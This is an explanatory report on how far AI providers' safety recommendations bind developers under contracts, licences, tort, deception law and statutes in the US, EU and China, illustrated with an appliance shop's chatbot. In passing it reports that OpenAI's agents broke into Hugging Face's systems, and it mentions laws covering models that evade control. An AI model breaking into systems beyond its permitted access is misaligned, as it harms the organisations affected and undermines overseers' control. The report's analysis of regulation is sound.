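The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement lets the company suspend a customer who violates its policies. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice first, but may act without notice where necessary. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, exclude any liability for a customer's losses from a suspension. Under such terms, if the appliance firm lost its chatbot in the week before Christmas, it would have to bear the losses.

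The contracts also determine who pays if a developer's customer is injured and sues the provider. OpenAI's agreement requires the developer to *indemnify* OpenAI (cover its costs) for any outside claim related to the developer's application, even if the developer broke no rule. According to an excerpt on ConductAtlas, Anthropic's equivalent covers claims related to the developer's data or to use that violates the policy. Following the policy therefore reduces a developer's exposure to these costs more with Anthropic than with OpenAI.

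OpenAI's agreement generally limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the limit doesn't apply to indemnities. A shop that pays OpenAI $3,000 a year could owe far more than that if one of the shop's customers, with a burned hand, sued OpenAI as well.

In return, OpenAI indemnifies developers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, a developer loses this protection if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant filtering or safety features. Ignoring some of OpenAI's advice can therefore have a financial cost, though probably a small one for the appliance firm. The moderation tool's thirteen categories don't include infringement, so the tool may not count as relevant.

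The same terms require developers to use the API "in accordance with the applicable documentation", which includes OpenAI's safety guide. Reading this clause to make the whole guide binding would go too far, because a developer who declines a recommendation hasn't acted against it, and OpenAI states that safety identifiers are not required. The clause has more force where the documentation sets a requirement, as when OpenAI forbids developers to process young children's personal data until they have turned off storage.

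Contract has two further weaknesses. The customer with the burned hand isn't a party to the shop's agreement with Anthropic, so she ordinarily can't sue the shop for breaking it. The rules on review and disclosure are also hard for a provider to check. Anthropic can see a prompt and a reply, but not whether a nurse read the reply before the customer did. OpenAI once dealt with this by approving each application before launch. According to its changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and dropped registration two weeks later. It now requires prior approval only in special cases, such as law enforcement or services that resell direct access to its models.

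### Licences without restrictions on use

When a model's weights are open, the licence takes the place of the API contract. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* makes a little of Meta's advice a condition of using the model. Developers must tell end users about known dangers of their system, and may not present the model's output as human-made or practise a profession without being licensed to do so. As with the API policies, the rules don't mention filters or testing, so a firm could comply while running Llama 3 without a filter.

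A breach gives Meta grounds to sue, but Meta may never learn of it unless somebody reports it to the email address Meta provides. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers produced by an automated process. If it doesn't, Meta would have to rely more on contract law, which is harder to use against somebody who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to Meta's terms.

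The licence can still deter a firm that wants to stay within the law, and its clearest restriction has little to do with safety. Meta doesn't grant companies based in the EU the right to build on its multimodal Llama models, although their customers may use products other companies build with them. If the appliance firm were based in Munich, it could not use Llama 4 for its chatbot, however carefully it filtered the replies.

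Meta dropped this approach for Muse Glimmer, which it released under the Apache 2.0 licence, as Hugging Face reported in August 2026. This standard open-source licence requires people who redistribute the material to keep certain notices and mark changed files, and it disclaims warranties, but it doesn't restrict what anyone may use the material for. The model card mentions a usage policy but doesn't link to it, and it would be hard to hold a developer to a document that Meta hadn't supplied.

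Other companies had already made the same choice. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, with a short usage policy that requires little more than obeying the law. Google attached a list of prohibited uses to its earlier Gemma models, then adopted Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses the same licence, and DeepSeek-R1 uses the similarly permissive MIT licence. Thinking Machines Lab is an exception because it still attaches an acceptable use policy.

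With Muse Glimmer, Meta no longer uses the licence to restrict developers and can only try to persuade them. Developers still have to obey the law, and a firm that rents the model from a cloud company also has to follow that company's terms. If the firm runs the model on its own machines, nobody has a contractual right to object when it leaves out every safeguard in the model card.

### Whether ignoring advice is negligent

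To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that the firm owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Published guidance bears mainly on what counts as reasonable care. In many US states, breaking a safety statute can be enough to prove carelessness. Ignoring a company's guide isn't enough on its own, but a court may consider the guide as evidence that the danger was known and a remedy was available.

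Courts have long held that a firm can be negligent even when it follows industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Carrying radios was not yet general practice, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A firm that doesn't test its chatbot therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its competitors don't test theirs.

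Hand later expressed the idea as a formula, *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. A firm is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a fixed warning to unplug any damaged appliance would cost the appliance firm $300 and remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $500,000 injury. The expected harm is $500, so leaving out the warning is careless. Judges rarely have such exact figures, but the formula shows why ignoring cheap, widely published advice carries the most legal risk. It would be much harder to argue that a shop was careless for not hiring a team to read flagged conversations.

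Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey apply this reasoning to companies that build AI in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024). They argue that companies that don't use leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability. The same logic should apply to a firm that builds on another company's model, although a court would expect less of a firm with one programmer than of OpenAI.

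The guides set no minimum level of performance, which limits their value as evidence. A claimant could use them to argue that a firm should have had some filter, but not that its filter needed 95 per cent recall instead of 75. OpenAI says its child-safety recommendations are not "a universal standard of care". "Standard of care" is a term from negligence law, and OpenAI presumably used it to discourage such arguments. A court could still consider the recommendations.

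The closest case to the appliance firm's is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after booking, contrary to the airline's policy. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a shop whose chatbot invents refund terms could also be held liable. The tribunal did not need a provider's guide to decide what reasonable care was.

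Cases about deaths have involved much larger claims but have resolved fewer legal questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been negligent.

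The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old, alleges that OpenAI's own moderation system had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and argued, among other things, that the teenager had broken its terms of use. The case had not reached trial by the end of 2025. If a developer's filter only logs warnings, the logs can become evidence that the developer knew of a danger and did nothing, while a usage policy can help the developer argue that the user was at fault. Not logging anything would be a poor response, since a firm that chose not to look could seem just as careless.

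### Whether claiming to follow advice is deceptive

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against business practices that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company that falsely advertised "We follow NIST's AI framework" could therefore face FTC action over the claim, even though the framework is voluntary.

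Online advertising provides a precedent. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Google of misrepresenting its privacy practices to users of Apple's Safari browser, partly by claiming to follow an industry body's voluntary code. Google paid $22.5 million to settle and denied wrongdoing. It faced a fine of that size because it was already under an order from an earlier case, so a small company's first false claim would be unlikely to have comparable consequences.

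Deception law also covers claims about quality. The commission alleged that DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the commission finalised the order in early 2025. A chatbot's owner should be equally careful with phrases such as "tested for safety", though "built responsibly" is vaguer and probably harder to challenge.

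This route binds firms only to what they have chosen to say, so a firm can avoid it by making no public statements. But model providers can require such statements. Anthropic's usage policy requires products for minors to comply with its separate guidelines, under which organisations should publicly state that they follow child-protection and privacy rules. Once an organisation publishes that statement, a regulator can hold the organisation to it.

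### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

Texas has the clearest link between law and a voluntary framework. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, names NIST's voluntary generative AI profile (Autio et al.). Lawyers disagree about what a firm gains by following it. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* treats substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a defence in itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a narrower defence for firms that discover their own violations.

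The statute's wording supports the narrower reading. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes there has been a violation
- testing, including red teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile or another recognised framework

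NIST's profile appears only as a condition of the last of these. Under the law's wording, a firm that followed the profile but learned of a violation from the attorney general couldn't use the defence. The defence would be open to a firm that had never heard of NIST if it found the problem through its own red teaming or a customer's complaint. The Texas law thus rewards two of the guides' standard recommendations, testing and a way to report problems, more directly than it rewards following NIST's profile.

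The defence is also less valuable than it sounds, because most of the law's prohibitions require intent, such as intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. An appliance shop whose chatbot gives bad advice by accident has no such intent. Even a firm that has broken the law gets 60 days after the attorney general's notice to fix the problem before it could face penalties. These are $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable, or $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one. Individuals can't sue under the law. The defence applies only to the attorney general's action for penalties, so it wouldn't protect the shop from a negligence claim by a customer who was burned.

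Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, it would have given a safe harbour to firms that followed NIST's framework or the international standard ISO 42001. The act never took effect, and the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law removes both the affirmative defences and the duty of care. The defences would be worth little without the duty, but developers have lost a reason to adopt NIST's framework.

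The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the state's earlier AI Act, regulates technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" such as those about jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Complying with the new law is no defence to a claim under any other law, and product liability law still applies in full.

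The new law also gives legal effect to some private documents, such as acceptable use policies. A chatbot that provides information or answers questions falls outside the law if nobody intends or configures it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output for them. The standard API policies may not satisfy the second condition, because Anthropic and OpenAI both allow many such decisions as long as a person reviews them. A cautious firm should therefore write the prohibition into its own terms.

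What a supplier documents, including in its instructions for use, can also determine who is legally liable. If a company sells software for scheduling interviews and an employer uses it to reject applicants, the employer may be liable for any resulting discrimination. The supplier is not liable under these provisions for a use that it didn't intend, document or advertise.

### The toaster complaint under all four routes

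Suppose the customer with the burned hand asks the appliance firm's chatbot whether she will get her money back, whether she needs a doctor, and whether she can keep using the toaster. The table shows what happens if the chatbot answers badly or never discloses that it is an AI.

| What goes wrong | Contract, if the model is Claude | Licence | Courts and regulators | Texas safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
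| It doesn't disclose that it is an AI | A breach, with possible suspension | Llama 3's policy bars passing output off as human; Apache 2.0 has no rule | Possible deception, especially if it claims to be human | Probably irrelevant |
| It promises a refund that the shop doesn't give | No specific rule | No specific rule | *Moffatt* suggests that the shop must pay | No help |
| It tells her that her burn doesn't need a doctor | A breach, unless a qualified person reviewed the advice | Llama 3's policy bars unlicensed medical practice; Apache 2.0 has no rule | Negligence, if the advice makes the injury worse | No help |
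| It tells her that the toaster is safe | No specific rule | Llama 3's policy requires disclosure of known dangers; Apache 2.0 has no rule | Negligence, if she is hurt again | No help |

Of these questions, an appliance firm is most likely to overlook the one about the doctor. Anthropic counts interpreting someone's symptoms to decide what care they need as high-risk medical advice, and few appliance firms employ a nurse who could check their chatbot's replies. General first-aid information is exempt, so the chatbot could show a standard page about burns and suggest calling a doctor or a health line.

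Refunds aren't on Anthropic's list of high-risk areas or among Colorado's consequential decisions, so having an employee approve them remains voluntary under both. But if the shop began to offer credit, Anthropic's policy would require a qualified person to review the chatbot's recommendation to refuse a customer an instalment plan before it took effect, and the refusal would probably count as a consequential decision in Colorado.

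The firm would take on more duties if it let the chatbot control a connected oven. For heating equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can observe and stop it at any time, and safety limits that work independently of the model. Household devices are exempt only if they stay within the manufacturer's built-in limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. An oven left on overnight might well cause more serious harm.

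## What does the law require that the guides only recommend?

The law requires very little of what the guides recommend for an ordinary product like the appliance firm's chatbot. The heaviest duties fall on large providers. Three US states have passed laws requiring them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the EU requires providers to document their models. Developers in the EU must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and California and New York require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users at risk of suicide. Of these jurisdictions, only China prescribes general content filtering, including the size of the keyword list.

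### Large providers in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws regulate "large frontier developers", which are providers in the sense used here. Under California's SB 53, a company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York first used a definition based on computing, but an amendment replaced it with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same revenue figure for the duty to hire an auditor under Illinois's SB 315. A small company that builds on someone else's model falls far below these thresholds.

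| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
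| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours. New York also sets up an office in its Department of Financial Services to evaluate the companies, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes.

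California and Illinois impose similar duties to publish. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a provider must review its framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased model weights and makes sure staff follow the framework. When the company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and states how far outside evaluators took part. California Legislature's *SB 53* additionally requires large providers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models.

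These laws give legal force to documents that companies used to write for themselves. In California, a large provider that breaks its own published framework can now be fined. But the statute doesn't set the level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, or how well those safeguards must work, so a provider can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. The fine is also small for companies of this size, since one million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that the framework duty covers.

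Illinois's audit is the main addition to this model. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets standards for the auditors' expertise and financial independence (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026) and regulates their access and the publication of their results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Latham & Watkins call it a compliance audit. An auditor would therefore check whether the company did what the law and the company's own framework require, and a company with an undemanding framework could presumably pass.

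These requirements all concern catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is much lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's framework. But the incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A chatbot that told hundreds of customers to keep using a sparking toaster would fit none of these categories.

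The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York's governor still signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. Illinois later passed SB 315, which provides for possible future federal rules. The state must list any federal requirements that are equivalent or stricter, and complying with those can satisfy the matching parts of the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

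### What an EU developer can expect from its provider

The EU's AI Act, unlike the US laws, gives developers a right to information about the model. Under Article 53, the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, a category that includes all the large language models discussed here, must give documentation to companies that build the model into their products. The documentation must let them understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the tasks the model is meant for, its usage policy, its maximum input length, the technical means needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

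The list doesn't include error rates. A provider has to say what its model is for, but no item requires it to report how often prompt injection succeeded against the model or how well its safeguards work in Polish. A developer could fairly argue that these are "limitations", but the annex doesn't settle the question.

A provider that releases a model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A restrictive licence such as Llama's doesn't qualify for the exemption. A developer who downloads a model below the compute threshold under Apache 2.0 has no legal claim to an explanation of its limits. So developers can have the weakest right to information about the models they must safeguard on their own.

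Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. They must test their models, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in a few lines each, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, turns them into procedures. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Signatories fill in a standard form about each model, and answer developers' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.
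- **Copyright.** They adopt a policy on what they collect for training and give rights holders a contact for complaints.
- **Safety and security**, for models with systemic risk only. They write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before its release, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Signing the code is voluntary and brings only a modest legal benefit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and says in its preamble that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers may demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but signing it doesn't prove that they comply. When the code opened in summer 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety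 chapter and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed is still bound by the Act, but it hasn't promised to answer a developer within 14 days.

### What the AI Office can now do

Providers' duties began in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Nobody could enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when the Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and issue fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than the state laws allow.

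The office began by sending model providers formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The public tone became sharper after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would also stop every product built on the model, which is one more reason for developers to keep their software able to switch models.

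Developers can start a case themselves. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three new channels. One lets downstream companies complain that a model's provider has not met its duties, such as documentation, and the other two serve the general public and whistleblowers. The article also reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, urged the office to be more active. He complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

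The AI Office won't normally supervise the appliance firm. Under the European Union's July amendments, the Office alone supervises AI products made by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, with some exceptions. It also has sole charge of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other products, and many countries have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

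### Chatbots and synthetic content in the EU

The AI Act uses "provider" for both the company that trains a model and the company that develops an AI system, meaning a finished product, and puts it into service under its own name. If the appliance firm builds its own chatbot on Claude, Anthropic is the provider of the model and the firm is the provider of the system. If the firm buys a finished chatbot from a software company, the software company is the system's provider and the firm is only a deployer.

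Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is the clearest case in which EU law requires something the guides recommend. Since 2 August 2026, the provider of a system that talks to people must design it so that they know this by the start of the conversation. The only general exception is where it is obvious to a reasonably observant person. A robot icon may not make it obvious, and a line of text is easy to add, so the provider should include one.

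The Act also requires machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, so that other software can detect them. The July amendments postponed this duty until 2 December for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. Newer systems had to comply from the start. This duty also falls on the system's provider, so the appliance firm has to consider marking its chatbot's replies. Text is the hardest medium to mark. In August, OpenAI described two methods, signed metadata and a watermark called SynthID, which by then had been extended to audio, but it presented text as a future step. The Act requires marking only as far as technically feasible, which probably protects a small firm whose supplier offers no way to mark text. The firm should still ask its supplier and keep the answer. The Commission has encouraged a separate code of practice for marking and labelling, and 高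 reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories.

Deployers also have duties, which apply without a transition period. They must label *deepfakes* (realistic fake images, audio or video). They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. If the appliance firm used an AI-generated video of a real chef praising its kettles, it would have to disclose that the video was artificial.

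Both providers and deployers must also support their staff's *AI literacy*. The amendments weakened this duty. Companies must now take measures that help staff acquire a sufficient level of knowledge, but they no longer have to ensure that staff reach it. An afternoon teaching support staff how the chatbot fails would probably be a reasonable start for a firm this small.

According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, breaking the transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its turnover. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so one with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

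### The EU's one rule about safeguards

EU law comes closest to requiring a filter in a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent. A company may not put a system on the market if making such material is its purpose. It also may not do so if two conditions are both met:

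- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

The preamble gives examples of safeguards much like those in the providers' guides: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts, classifying and filtering content, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report material. The law doesn't require any particular one. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Like the guides, the law sets no numerical threshold, but a regulator can now ask for evidence that the safeguards meet this standard. Violating one of the Act's bans carries its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per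 cent of turnover.

This ban poses little risk to the appliance firm's text chatbot. But if the firm added a feature that puts customers' photographs into a picture of their new kitchen, somebody could upload a photograph of a neighbour and ask for an image of her without clothes. If the underlying image model would produce the image, the result is foreseeable, and the firm, as the system's provider, would need safeguards that reliably prevent it. Relying on the model's own refusals without testing them would be risky. A deployer that merely uses someone else's tool breaks the ban only if it sets out to make such material.

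### When changing a model makes the developer its provider

Fine-tuning could in principle make a developer the provider of a general-purpose model, with the documentation duties that involves. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set the cutoff at a third of the computing used to train the original model. A developer who doesn't know that figure can instead use a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10<sup>23</sup> if it doesn't. The guidelines aren't binding, but they state how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

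Hardly any developer will cross this threshold. Suppose the appliance firm fine-tunes a model with 30 billion parameters on 10,000 old customer emails of 1,000 tokens each. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so one pass through the emails needs roughly 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Even the lower fixed threshold, a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, is about 18,000 times higher. If the firm did cross it, its duties, such as documenting the new training data, would cover only the modification.

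A developer is more likely to take on new duties by changing what a product is for. The Act classes some uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never changes the model's parameters. It then needs risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. The original provider must supply documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer planning such a change should therefore read the supplier's terms first. A separate rule requires whoever supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help it will give, even if the model is general-purpose with open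 weights.

These duties haven't started yet. The amendments moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were unprepared. For now, the main EU rule on human review comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which predates the AI Act. Under that regulation, a company generally may not leave a decision with legal or similarly significant effects entirely to software, and where an exception allows it, the person affected can usually demand human review. Refusing someone credit may well count as significant, though refusing a €30 refund probably doesn't.

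Some US rules on human review are narrower and stricter. A California law in force since 2025 bars health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary and requires a licensed professional to make that decision. A 2025 Illinois law prohibits therapists from using treatment plans written by AI unless they have reviewed and approved them. Both laws apply to named professions, where a legislature could specify exactly who should review what, a question the general guides leave open.

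### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A company may not offer such a chatbot without a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. The company must publish details of the procedure on its website and, from July 2027, report every year how many referrals it made.

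If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is an AI. When the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they aren't talking to a human. For these users, the operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

SB 243 also lets anyone injured by an operator's violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The state laws on frontier models give injured users no such right. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. It also requires reminders for users of all ages at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. The attorney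 general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

An operator can't refer a user to a hotline without first detecting a message that calls for a referral, so in practice these laws require some kind of detection. They set no standard for how well it must work, such as a minimum recall, and an operator could use a trained classifier, a policy-reading filter or the companion model itself. Detectors that differ widely in how many of these messages they catch could all be part of a lawful procedure, at least until a court rules on one.

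The laws also cover only some types of product. California exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service, so the appliance firm needs no such procedure. But a lonely customer may still write to a shop's chatbot late at night because it is available. The low threshold for signs of self-harm, with a helpline message approved by staff, is therefore still good advice for the shop, though the law doesn't require it.

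Since 2019, it has been illegal in California to mislead someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something. The law protects a company that clearly discloses the bot, so a shop that sells to Californians has a good reason to disclose even though SB 243 doesn't cover it.

### China prescribes the filter

China regulates in detail that the guides avoid. Its 2023 Interim Measures are the binding rules for generative AI offered to the public, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discusses an earlier draft of the technical requirements. The finished national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended,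 not compulsory. But it supports the filing process for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, says such standards become obligations in practice once regulators rely on them.

The standard applies to anyone who offers the service through a chat window or an API, so it covers both providers and developers. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, violence and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations (such as infringing intellectual property), harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services.

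| What the service prepares | Minimum size | How assessors test it | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | No separate accuracy test | None |
| Questions that may draw out harmful content | 2,000, updated monthly | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
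| Questions the model should answer | 500, updated monthly | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data | No minimum | At least 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | 96% and 98% acceptable |

Only the 90 per cent figure appears among the standard's main requirements. The other figures in the table come from an appendix, marked "for reference", on how to carry out an assessment. The per-risk minimums for keywords add up to 2,500, so a service has wide discretion over the other 7,500.

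Services must also check what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means. They must announce that they will suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material. They must also employ enough monitoring staff for their size and offer a complaints channel, with a time limit for handling complaints. Each of these requirements resembles something in the American companies' guides. For models that run on a user's own device, the standard expressly requires a check on the output as well, using technologies such as keyword libraries.

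The pass rates don't measure those filters. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing, so a service can't reach 90 per cent by putting a good output filter behind a bad model. The standard suggests a number of keywords for the input filter but sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. A filter could therefore have all 10,000 keywords and still block the customer who wrote that she could kill whoever packed her toaster.

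The standard's limit on refusals is more original, and none of the American guides sets one. The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnicity, history and heroes, along with gender, age and health, so a service can't pass by refusing everything sensitive. But a test with 300 questions is rather imprecise. A model whose true refusal rate on acceptable questions is 6 per cent would stay within the limit of 15 refusals roughly a quarter of the time by chance.

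A service also writes its own question banks within the required categories, so it can raise its pass rate by choosing easier questions. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say it is "unclear how enforceable" the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese companies. Still, a regulator can ask to see the question bank and repeat the test, which nobody can do with the appliance firm's 200 awkward questions.

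Other countries could borrow the method without the list of risks. Minimum test sizes, a pass rate for the unfiltered model and a cap on needless refusals would work just as well for false refund promises as for political speech. But as the political categories show, whoever writes the list of things to filter decides what people may read, and requiring weekly keyword updates lets that list grow quickly.

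### Five recommendations and their legal force

If the appliance firm sells only in the EU, its chatbot must disclose that it is an AI. The firm must also mark synthetic content where feasible and help its staff understand the system. The AI Act does not require a complaints button or, for a text chatbot, a content filter. If the firm sells only in the United States, it has even fewer AI-specific duties, and its contract with the model's provider may require more than any statute does. The table shows the position in December 2026 for an ordinary developer and notes special cases.

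| Recommendation | Advice | Contract | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs | Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic recommend it | Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies don't generally require it | China requires it for the services its standard covers. California and New York require companion chatbots to respond to suicidal messages, which takes some detection |
| Filter outputs | Meta and Microsoft recommend it | Not generally required, but OpenAI may withdraw its copyright protection from developers who switch off relevant filters | China requires it for models on users' devices. The EU requires adequate safeguards against abuse and intimate images, and filtering is one option |
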